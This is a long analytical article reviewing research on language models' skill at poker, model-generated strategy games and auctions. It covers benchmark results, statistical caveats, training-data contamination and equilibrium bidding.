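| Player | Without PokerSkill (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) | Improvement |
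|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 4.9 | −5.7 ± 4.1 | 7.5 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | −8.0 ± 5.7 | 12.4 ± 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 5.5 | −8.7 ± 12.5 | 8.3 ± 13.7 |
| Rules with no language model | | −13.2 ± 3.7 | |

The intervals here are based on the assumption that the paper reports standard errors, as in the caption of its results table. The same figures are labelled 95% intervals in an appendix, but those copied from Provost and colleagues are standard errors. If they are all standard errors, the improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7.

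### Whose skill does the score measure?

The last row of the table shows a version without a language model. It used the same analyzer, library and budgets, and always took the first action on the list of allowed ones. This set of rules cannot reason about anything new, yet it lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5, the best model playing without help.

GPT-5.5 still contributed something, because combining it with the rules did better than the rules alone by 7.5 ± 5.6. The evidence is weaker for the Claude models: Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the rules by 5.2 ± 6.8 and Opus 4.7 by 4.5 ± 13.1, so either might have added nothing. Even GPT-5.5's contribution is hard to interpret, because the rules-only player always takes the first allowed action, which is a crude way to choose. A slightly better hand-written rule might close part of the gap without a language model.

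The paper's title says that models can play expert-level poker "without Training or Solvers". The system doesn't consult a solver during play, but the experts who wrote its library had studied solver results for years, and the library's opening tables give frequencies based on their knowledge of equilibrium play. Li and colleagues argue that professionals also learn from solvers before they play. They do, but they have to remember the lessons and recognize when they apply, whereas PokerSkill's software stores the lessons and selects the relevant ones for the model.

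Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated how much of the improvement comes from the expert system and how much from the model's judgment. Choosing at random from the allowed actions would show how much the limits achieve by themselves, and putting a small, weak model in the same scaffold would show whether choosing among those actions requires much skill. Another test would give GPT-5.5 the analyzer's description of the cards without any advice. If most of the improvement remained, the model's main problem would be reading the situation, and if it disappeared, the problem would be a lack of strategy. For now, −13.2 is the better estimate of GPT-5.5's own poker skill, and −5.7 measures how well it plays with expert help.

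### Letting the model ask a solver

Dai and colleagues gave a model more direct help by letting it query a solver. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of expert-style reasoning that include a solver query. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the solver's action, keeping to the required format and making queries that run. In the finished system, ToolPoker, the model begins to reason about a hand and sends one query. The reply contains the recommended action and figures such as the chance of winning, which the model uses to complete its explanation and choose its move.

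They also trained a version that had to play without the solver. It learned from about 5,000 examples that paired a solver's actions with written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning based on how good each action was. The table gives average winnings in chips against four conventional poker programs, with 100 games against each:

| Player | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | −73.0 | −121.6 |
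| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without a solver to query | −40.5 | −77.6 |
| o4-mini, no extra training | −2.6 | −42.2 |
| ToolPoker | +6.8 | +45.0 |

A hundred games is a small sample. In limit hold'em, o4-mini won 111 chips from one program and lost 105 to another, but a player can win or lose up to 99 chips in a single hand. ToolPoker lost 3 chips to the equilibrium program in Leduc hold'em and 5 to its counterpart in limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues attribute these losses to occasional failed queries, but luck would explain them just as well.

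ToolPoker's results reveal even less about the model's own judgment than PokerSkill's. In PokerSkill, the model still has to choose among several reasonable actions, whereas ToolPoker's model only has to send a valid query and copy the answer, which a short script could do. The model also explains the answer in words, and the judge model gave these explanations nearly perfect grades, so they could be useful for teaching poker. Both of Dai and colleagues' games are also much smaller than no-limit hold'em, so ToolPoker's scores can't be compared with those against GTO Wizard.

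The version that could not query a solver is more informative about what training can achieve. In Leduc hold'em, its grade for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93 out of 2, almost matching a professional's, but its grade for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The model had learned to write like an expert, but it still misjudged the chances of winning and the opponent's likely hands, and it kept losing.

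### Contests between models

In other tests, models play each other, and the winners have varied. OpenAI's o3 won PokerBattle.ai, TechRadar reported. GPT 5.2 led the ratings at Vals AI, and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the best bots in the contest run by Kumar and colleagues.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle's poker contest began on February 2, 2026. According to Kelly, the eight highest-ranked models were to play a heads-up knockout over three days, and the organizers planned to publish the full leaderboard after the final on February 4. Kelly's announcement appeared on the opening day, before there was a winner.

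The leaderboard, with its 900,000 paired hands, is better evidence of skill than the knockout, where one unlucky match can eliminate a model and the winner never faces most of the field. For Game Arena's first event, a chess tournament in August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* likewise presented the knockout as an exhibition and based the ranking on matches between all the models.

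*Poker Arena*, published in June 2026, put seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands. The intervals below come from the variation between sessions:

| Model | Total winnings | Sessions won | Hands won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 ± 9,900 | 14 | 194 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 ± 6,300 | 8 | 190 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 ± 5,400 | 5 | 146 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 ± 7,000 | 9 | 180 |
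| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 ± 5,200 | 4 | 97 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 ± 5,400 | 7 | 130 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | −12,558 ± 5,800 | 3 | 63 |

Only Claude's winnings and Kimi's losses are clearly different from zero. Luck also matters more than it would over 1,000 hands with fixed blinds, because the blinds rose from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100 during each session. A pot of ten big blinds was worth $100 at the start and $1,000, a whole starting stack, by the end, so the last five hands of each session could outweigh the rest.

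The models played in very different styles. Gemini voluntarily put money into the pot in only 14.8% of hands, compared with 28.6% for Claude and 32% for GPT-5.4. Grok bet or raised more than three times as often as it called, and Claude did so about two and a half times as often, whereas Kimi called more often than it bet or raised.

The researchers also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of play. They based most of the scores on records of the models' actions or on checks of their written reasoning against the facts. Other models helped to judge bluffing and how well the models read their opponents. Grok had the highest average, 0.614, and Claude was only fifth, with 0.575. They conclude that ranking models by a single number, such as winnings, is misleading.

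But the nine scores may be the less reliable guide. The composure score measures how little a model's style changes after a bad loss, so a model that always plays badly in the same way can do well on it. The mixing score rewards variety in a model's actions, so a player who acted at random would do very well. Adaptability depends partly on whether profits improve, so luck still affects it. Averaging the nine gives composure as much weight as bet sizing, with no evidence that the two matter equally for winning. Models that won more chips did tend to have higher averages (rank correlation 0.57), but with seven models this is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

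A separate experiment tested whether notes from earlier play help. In the main sessions, models could keep a notebook of up to 16,000 characters and update it after each hand, but it was empty at the start of every session. In the experiment, three models played ten pairs of sessions, with and without notes from earlier play. GPT-5.4's result was about 115 chips per session higher with the notes, while Kimi's was 109 lower and Claude's was 43 lower, but none of these differences is statistically significant (*p*-values from 0.09 to 0.12). GPT-5.4's results varied so much that it would take about 30 pairs of sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 115-chip effect. The harness also hides the models' names behind aliases that stay fixed only within a session. If it reassigned them between sessions, an old note about one opponent could have misled a model about another.

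## Do models still play well in games they have never seen?

The text that models learn from includes poker books, forum posts and solver output, so a model that finds the right move in a famous game may have read it or worked it out. Researchers call this training-data contamination. Kuhn poker is an extreme case because its whole solution fits in a table of twelve entries. Fixed sets of games can also become saturated, which means the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer rank them.

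A model can't have memorized the solution to a new game, but it can still use general knowledge, such as the value of bluffing sometimes or of counting the cards already played. Shadarevian and colleagues allow this because they set out to measure the transfer of general strategic knowledge.

### Old games in disguise

The easiest way to make a game unfamiliar is to reword it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests this with tic-tac-toe and Nim. In one disguised version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, a three-by-three grid where the sets of three that add up to 15 are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. The models did more reasoning when the rules were disguised, but they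 played about as well as before and made similar mistakes. The paper concludes that the mistakes come from reasoning during play, not from faulty memory. However, the models often named the original game in their reasoning, so they could still have used what they remembered about it.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested the more basic skill of following rules. They selected 35 games from public collections, all written in a formal logic language, and asked models for the position after a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 96% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 31%, although most of the individual facts in Llama's answers were correct. The researchers also replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" with placeholders, unrelated words or random strings. Three of the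 four models did well in most settings, but accuracy fell when models had to simulate more moves.

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers every game in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables. Swapping the labels on either player's options doesn't change the game, so each game appears in four of these tables. That leaves 576 / 4 = 144 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each game, GPT-4o wrote five stories with the same payoffs, about subjects such as business, law and transportation. The models being tested had to name every equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, or answer that there was none.

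GPT-4o found the full answer 52% of the time when it replied at once and 80% when it reasoned first. It did well on games with one equilibrium (92%) but badly on games with none (35%), where it tended to name one anyway. Several models did worse when games were presented as stories than when they were given only the payoffs, so their performance depended partly on the presentation. In a later revision of the paper, o3-mini scored 93% on the payoff-only version, and Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored about 99%, so that version can barely distinguish better models.

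Wang and colleagues can make the test harder by giving a model several games at once and counting its answer as correct only if it solves them all. Scores then fall, but this would happen even if each game were no harder than before, because a model that solves 93% of single games would solve all ten games in a set only about half the time.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes training models on newly generated payoff tables, which they can't have memorized. Before this training, adding solved examples to the prompt lowered success on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%, perhaps because the examples encouraged the models to copy a pattern instead of calculating. After training, the models' answers barely changed when the researchers added a constant to the payoffs or rescaled them, as expected if the models were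 computing an equilibrium.

A familiar game can also pose new problems if the opponents are new. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can't easily rely on memorization in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against unfamiliar and partly random rivals. That seems right for individual moves, but much has been written about which general strategies do well in such tournaments, and a model can apply that advice against new opponents.

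### Games invented by a model

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write a program for each. They discarded games that crashed, ran past 100 moves or needed too much computation. For each of the others, they trained a program by having it play against itself for a million steps, and saved copies along the way. They kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the losing copy as the language models' opponent so that every game was winnable. The 126 games they kept form a test called gg-bench.

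The models read the rules and chose from a list of legal moves. GPT-4o won 9% of its games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10%, DeepSeek-R1 33% and o1 36%, with margins of error of 3 to 6 points. The stronger copies of the learning program won 91% against the same opponents. Part of that difference comes from practice, since the opponents had trained on each game. They also simulated 100 continuations before every move. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about how well current models play.

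A game written by a model may also be less new than it looks. In Isolation, one of the 126 games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They can't claim a square next to one already claimed, and a player who can't move loses. This is a version of Dawson's chess, a puzzle from the 1930s. The first player can win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves, a trick that works in many games. Novelty also depends on which model writes the games. When Verma and colleagues used GPT-4o, only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the checks, and 8 of those were close to tic-tac-toe.

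### How GENSTRAT makes a game

Shadarevian and colleagues wanted hidden information in every game and direct control over difficulty, so their system, GENSTRAT, assembles games from prepared parts. A whole number called a seed determines the random choices, so the same seed and settings always produce the same game. The generator first chooses the sequence of phases and the branches between them. It then fills in the deck, the hand sizes, the order of betting, any auctions or simultaneous choices, the chances to peek at cards, and the scoring. Every game is a two-player, zero-sum contest for chips, and Kuhn poker belongs to the same family.

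Parts combined at random often make a bad game. Software therefore plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if any of these is true:

- The players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions in the rules are nearly always true or nearly always false.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
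- The rules contain a branch that play can never reach.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. A game that is fair under random play could still favor one seat when both players are good, but the tournament's paired deals cancel that advantage.

Seed 4643 produces one of the more complicated games. The deck has eight cards, the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each get three cards and 10 chips, and put 3 chips in the pot. Alice secretly sees one of Bob's cards if hers are all clubs or all hearts, and Bob gets the same secret look at one of hers under slightly different conditions. In the first betting round, players can bet any amount they have. If both still have more than 3 chips, a second round with 1-chip bets follows. Before it, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of paying a chip for it. Both then draw a card, and the player with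 more chips gets another secret look.

After the betting, if either player has a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and chips change hands according to a table. If Alice has a king, each player may also swap a random card with the other. The player with the higher total card value wins the pot. A pair of jacks adds 3 points to a player's total, and each king subtracts 3.

Poker habits are misleading in this game, because a king is worth 13 − 3 = 10, no more than a ten, and a pair of jacks (25) beats a pair of queens (24). Paying for the peek is also a mistake. Six of the eight cards are dealt at the start and the players draw the last two, so after the draw each player can work out the opponent's whole hand by elimination. A player who peeks just before the draw learns nothing they wouldn't know right after it. No model can have been trained on this analysis of the game, but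 counting cards is the kind of general knowledge that should transfer.

### Measuring complexity

The researchers describe each game with five measures, which they compute from play between simple strategies, without any language model:

- *State space* is the number of different situations that players meet in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- *Temporal contingency* is how much the comparison between actions depends on how the rest of the deal goes.
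- *Opponent dependence* is how much that comparison changes from one opponent to another.
- *Information* is how many chips a search program loses if it ignores its own cards when planning.
- *Precision* is the cost of a near miss, such as betting 4 chips when 5 is best.

Temporal contingency turns out to matter most. To measure it, the researchers replay each available action under the same 360 combinations of later choices, opponents and unseen cards. They then split the variance of the results into three parts:

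*V*(total) = *V*(action) + *V*(circumstances) + *V*(interaction).

The first part is large if one action is better on average, and the second is large if some deals are lucky whatever the player does. The third is large if the best action changes with the circumstances. The score is the third part's share of the total. The name is a little misleading, because hidden cards also count as circumstances. Guessing the side of a hidden coin for one chip gets the maximum score of 1, although it involves no planning. Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge this.

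The tournament used 50 of the 2,000 games. They were picked one at a time, each being the game least like those already picked, based on six earlier measures that needed less computation. The 50 games therefore cover the generator's range, including its extremes, and are not a typical sample.

### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches, or 20,206 paired deals. Nine played in April and May 2026, each against all the others. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked with an asterisk, joined in September. Ratings are in chips per game:

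| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Paired deals | Rating on the eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | 690 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | 2,326 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | 500 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | 5,245 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | 2,039 | +0.72 |
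| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | 680 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | 4,700 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | 4,917 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | 4,699 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | 4,925 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | 4,713 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | 4,978 | −4.05 |

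The September models' ranks are the least certain because these models played fewer deals and each met only three to five opponents, often just one in a given game. GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly even with GPT-5.4 (+0.02) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.05), so its first place comes largely from its results against Fable 5.1 and Llama. The broad groups are more reliable than the order within them. When the researchers removed one game at a time and recalculated the ranks, models changed places only within their group.

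The gap between the best and worst model is 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games, compared with 3.3 overall. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.5 also grows, from 1.3 to 2.7, so Llama isn't the only cause. Some of the increase comes from how the hardest games were chosen, because the researchers fitted their hardness score to the differences in how models performed. But the gap is still 5.2 chips when the eight games are chosen by temporal contingency alone, without using any results. Higher stakes explain another part of the increase. After adjusting for the size of each game's typical wins and losses, the gap on the hardest games is 1.35 times the overall gap, down from 1.7.

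Weak and strong models seem to lose chips in different ways. When the three weakest models play the top six, 56% of their losses come from deals in which they hold weak cards, and the mistake that loses them the most chips is calling a bet with such a hand. The top models rarely make that mistake. They differ from each other mainly in hard games where decisions at different times depend heavily on one another (high temporal contingency).

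### Near-perfect play in small games, losses in hold'em

Because a ranking doesn't show how good the best model is, Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal (0.46 to 1.32).

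Scores for single decisions, available for 24 of the games, are more precise. From the easiest third of the games to the hardest, the frontier models' share of zero-regret moves fell from 98% to 93%, and the weakest models' share fell from 89% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.1% overall and at least 98.6% in each third. Like the other models, it doesn't mix its actions as equilibrium play requires, and it changed its answer in only 9% of the situations that call for mixing. An opponent who exploited this perfectly could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from it.

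Yet GPT-5.4, second in this tournament, lost 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands in the hold'em test by Provost and colleagues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. Familiarity can't explain these losses, because hold'em is by far the better-known game. The best models can clearly play small betting games well without extra guidance, although Li and colleagues concluded from the hold'em losses that models cannot play poker well without it.

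The strength of the opponent doesn't explain it either. Models broke even against exact equilibria but lost to a program that only approximates one. An equilibrium player can respond poorly to moves that a good opponent would never make, which may have reduced the models' losses, but the regret scores don't depend on which opponent the models faced.

Size is a better explanation. Only small games could be solved, so the solved games leave out most of the hardest ones. Even a sample of play from one of the hardest games reaches millions of distinct situations, and hold'em is far larger still. Most frontier models made more mistakes as the solved games got harder. GPT-6 Astra did not, but it has no published hold'em score in this test, so its results don't show whether near-perfect play continues in a much larger game.

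Longer games add to the problem because they give a player more chances to make a mistake. GPT-5.4 made 11,021 moves in 4,652 tournament matches, or about 2.4 per match, while a hand of hold'em has up to four betting rounds. A player who errs in 2% of decisions would make at least one mistake in about 5% of deals with 2.4 decisions and about 10% of deals with five.

Those mistakes can also lose more chips in hold'em, where each player has 200 big blinds and the pot can multiply from round to round. A single mistake that lost 18 big blinds every 100 hands would account for GPT-5.4's whole loss, even if it played everything else perfectly. A model can therefore get a high share of its moves right and still do poorly.

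The contrast is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4 loses 0.18 big blinds per hand in hold'em. If one chip is roughly comparable to one big blind, the matches against equilibrium couldn't have detected a loss of that size, because their interval extends to −0.24. A fairer comparison would start with a solved game and increase the stacks or add betting rounds, one change at a time, while the game is still small enough to solve.

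### Does the ranking carry over to other games?

The researchers next drew ten new betting games and, before any matches were played, predicted each model's strength in them from the first 50 games. Over 440 matches, the predicted and observed rankings had a rank correlation of 0.96.

They also tried generated card games without betting, and built six new games with other parts of the engine, including a negotiation:

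| Games | Rank correlation with the tournament ratings |
|---|---|
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Hidden Agenda (secret objectives, stealing and accusations) | 0.88 |
| Market Salad (drafting cards, some of them harmful) | 0.66 |
| Declare Race (timing and bluffing) | 0.84 |
| Board game on hexagons with hidden areas | 0.79 |
| Repeated market competition | 0.78 |
| Contract negotiation | 0.82 |
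| The six new games combined | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach with these ten models than it sounds, because the five frontier models all finish above the other five in the combined results. A ranking that put the frontier models in the top half and ordered each half at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The combined ranking also hides differences between games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but only sixth to eighth in the three new card games.

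Perhaps the ranking only reflects which models are better at everything. To check, the researchers used LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by which replies people prefer. Its scores have a correlation of 0.75 with the tournament ratings and 0.72 with strength in the six new games. A partial correlation removes what two rankings share with a third:

(0.95 − 0.75 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.89.

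The published figure is 0.90, slightly different because the 0.75 includes an eleventh model. The tournament therefore measures something about playing games that LMArena does not. For example, GPT-6 Astra is only fifth among these models on LMArena, while Fable 5.1 is first. The interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because there are so few models. LMArena also measures what people like in a chatbot, which is only one way to define general ability.

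The researchers also tested whether models were winning by recognizing poker. If they were, the usual ranking should appear most clearly in the games most like Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. After adjusting for the five measures of complexity, a game's similarity to poker made no detectable difference. Without that adjustment, the frontier models' lead was larger in the games least like poker.

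## How well do models bid in auctions?

In several kinds of auction, a short formula gives the equilibrium bid, whereas finding the equilibrium of a poker game usually takes a solver. Researchers can therefore compare each of a model's bids with the equilibrium bid, and luck affects the score much less than in hold'em.

### The right bid

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 80 should bid 80, whatever the others do. Bidding 90 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 80 and 90. If that bid is 85, the bidder wins, pays 85 and loses 5, while a bid of 80 would have lost the auction. If the bidder bids 70 and the highest rival bid is 75, the bidder loses an auction that a bid of 80 would have won at a profit of 5.

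In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Bidding 80 can't earn anything, so the bidder has to bid less and accept a lower chance of winning. Suppose there are three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. They are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of their value. If the two rivals do this, a bid of *b* wins when both their values are below 1.5*b*, so the average profit is

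(80 − *b*) × (1.5*b*/100)²,

which is largest when *b* = 160/3, or about 53:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit from winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 46% | 35 | 15.9 |
| 53.3 | 64% | 26.7 | 17.1 |
| 60 | 81% | 20 | 16.2 |
| 70 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 79 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The best bid stays at 53 even if the rivals bid 80% of their values, because this lowers the chance of winning by the same proportion for every bid in the relevant range. In equilibrium, each of *n* bidders bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value, so in an auction with five bidders, one with a value of 80 would bid 64.

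In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps and each bidder stays or leaves for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. A bidder who values the item at 80 should stay until the price reaches 80. The result is the same as in a sealed-bid second-price auction, but the right strategy is easier to see. Leaving early earns nothing, and planning to leave at 80 can't earn less. With sealed bids, a bid of 90 might win at a low price and a bid of 80 might lose. To see that 90 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

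### The winner's curse

In the auctions described so far, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, such as one for an oil field, the item is worth the same to everyone, but bidders can only estimate its value.

Suppose an item is worth 100 and each of three bidders' estimates can be off by up to 20 in either direction. On average, the lowest, middle and highest estimates will be 90, 100 and 110. If everyone bids their estimate in a first-price auction, the winner pays 110 and loses 10. Economists call this the winner's curse: the estimates are right on average, but the winner is the bidder with the highest one. In a second-price auction, the winner would pay 100 and break even. With seven bidders, the two highest estimates average 115 and 110, so the winner loses money under both rules. A careful bidder asks what the item is worth if their own estimate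 turns out to be the highest, and bids less when there are more rivals.

### Five models in seven formats

Shah, Zhu and colleagues compared models with people in seven kinds of auction in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026). They ran more than 1,000 auctions, mostly with three copies of the same model bidding against each other. In the basic version, values ranged from 0 to 49. They instructed each model to maximize its expected profit and left it free to bid above its value, which Duan and colleagues' prompt forbids. In three formats, the bidders' values were affiliated, meaning they shared a common part, so a bidder with a high value could expect rivals to have high values too.

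The table shows the average distance between the actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. Dashes mark cells with almost no usable bids:

| Format | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
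| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 30.9 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Clock, exits visible | 3.5 | – | – | 0.8 | 5.7 | – |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it. It has no scores for the clock auctions because it stated the right strategy immediately instead of going through the price steps, so the test harness recorded no bids.

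In second-price auctions, people and models often erred in opposite directions. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, 67% of people's bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below it. Among model bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94% of Llama's and all of Gemini's. Only Claude mostly overbid, in about two-thirds of such cases. In first-price auctions, people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all tended to bid above the equilibrium.

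The order of difficulty was more similar between models and people. Five formats had no common values, and in eight of the ten possible pairs of these, GPT-4o and people did worse in the same format. Claude and Gemini also mostly agreed with people, while Llama reversed the order of the three formats it could play. Shah and colleagues conclude that models could help auction designers guess which of two formats people will find harder, but not how far or in which direction people will err.

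The human figures are rough because the researchers had to reconstruct bids from published summaries. The first-price figure comes from auctions with five bidders, in which people bid close to their full value, about 25% above equilibrium. With three bidders, as in the models' auctions, the same behavior would be 50% above equilibrium, so the similar scores for people and GPT-4o don't mean they bid alike. The reconstruction may also exaggerate people's error, because paid subjects would have earned almost nothing by bidding their full value.

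### One habit, two opposite errors

Much of this pattern arises because GPT-4o discounts its bids by nearly the same amount whatever the payment rule. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that its written plans included bidding below its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price ones. It bid 82% of its value on average in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price auctions. It also bid 88% in third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid and the equilibrium with three bidders is to bid twice the value.

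Always bidding the same share of one's value can by itself make one auction format look harder than another. With three bidders, someone who always bids 88% of their value is 12% too low in a second-price auction and 32% too high in a first-price one, so the first-price auction looks harder, as it does for people. Someone who always bids 45%, roughly as Llama did, is 55% too low in the second-price auction and about 33% too low in the first-price one, which reverses the order. The agreement between people and models on these two formats is therefore weak evidence that they find the same things difficult. This habit doesn't explain why bids improve in clock auctions.

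Errors of the same size also cost bidders different amounts of money. For the bidder with a value of 80 whose rivals bid at equilibrium, GPT-4o's average error in a second-price auction would lower the bid from 80 to 73 and reduce expected profit by only about 2%. Its average error in a first-price auction would raise the bid from 53 to 68 and reduce expected profit by 30%.

### Losses in common-value auctions

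GPT-4o clearly fell for the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues varied the number of bidders and recorded the winner's profit:

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: profitable wins | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: profitable wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

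People's losses grow with competition too. In a 1986 experiment, the average loss rose from about $1.68 with four bidders to $3.68 with seven.

In the study's standard settings, the item was worth between 20 and 29, or 24.5 on average, so an average loss of 5.55 implies an average winning bid of about 30, which is more than the item could be worth. A bidder who knew the range had no reason to bid above 29, even without understanding the winner's curse. Limiting bids to 29 would not have prevented the losses, because paying 29 for an item worth 24.5 on average still loses 4.5.

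GPT-5-mini also made substantial errors here, 30% in first-price auctions and 15% in second-price ones, although it had bid almost perfectly with private values. This suggests that it could apply standard formulas but didn't adjust enough for the likelihood that a winning bidder has overestimated the value. Each figure rests on only 30 observations, so the evidence is thin. The textbook solution also assumes that values vary much more widely than estimation errors. In these auctions the estimation errors were larger, so the exact percentages are hard to interpret.

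### Which presentations improve bidding?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models bid better when the same auction looks different. They gave four older models private values from $0 to $49 and compared a sealed second-price auction with a clock. These are the average differences between bid and value:

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
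| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models could not see when rivals left the clock auction, so they improved without learning more about the competition. They only had to answer a series of yes-or-no questions.

The researchers then kept the sealed bid and added a few sentences to the prompt. Here the measure is the average error in either direction, so high and low bids can't cancel:

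| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens after winning and after losing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| States that all bidders are rational and all know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Describes the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
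| Asks what the others think the bidder will do | $3.16 | $3.87 |
| Asks what the others will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The most helpful text nearly gives the models the answer, since it also explains that the bid does not set the payment. Asking the models to reason about their rivals made them bid worse, because it encouraged them to adjust their bids when the right bid in this auction doesn't depend on the rivals.

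The improvements in the first two rows are each statistically significant on their own (*p* = 0.017 and 0.015), but narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 texts the researchers tried. They also aren't significant in a stricter test that treats each model as one observation, though with four models that test has little power.

Describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock auction improves models' bids less reliably than running an actual clock auction. Shah and colleagues told models to think of their sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% of the average value and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

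### What the plans revealed

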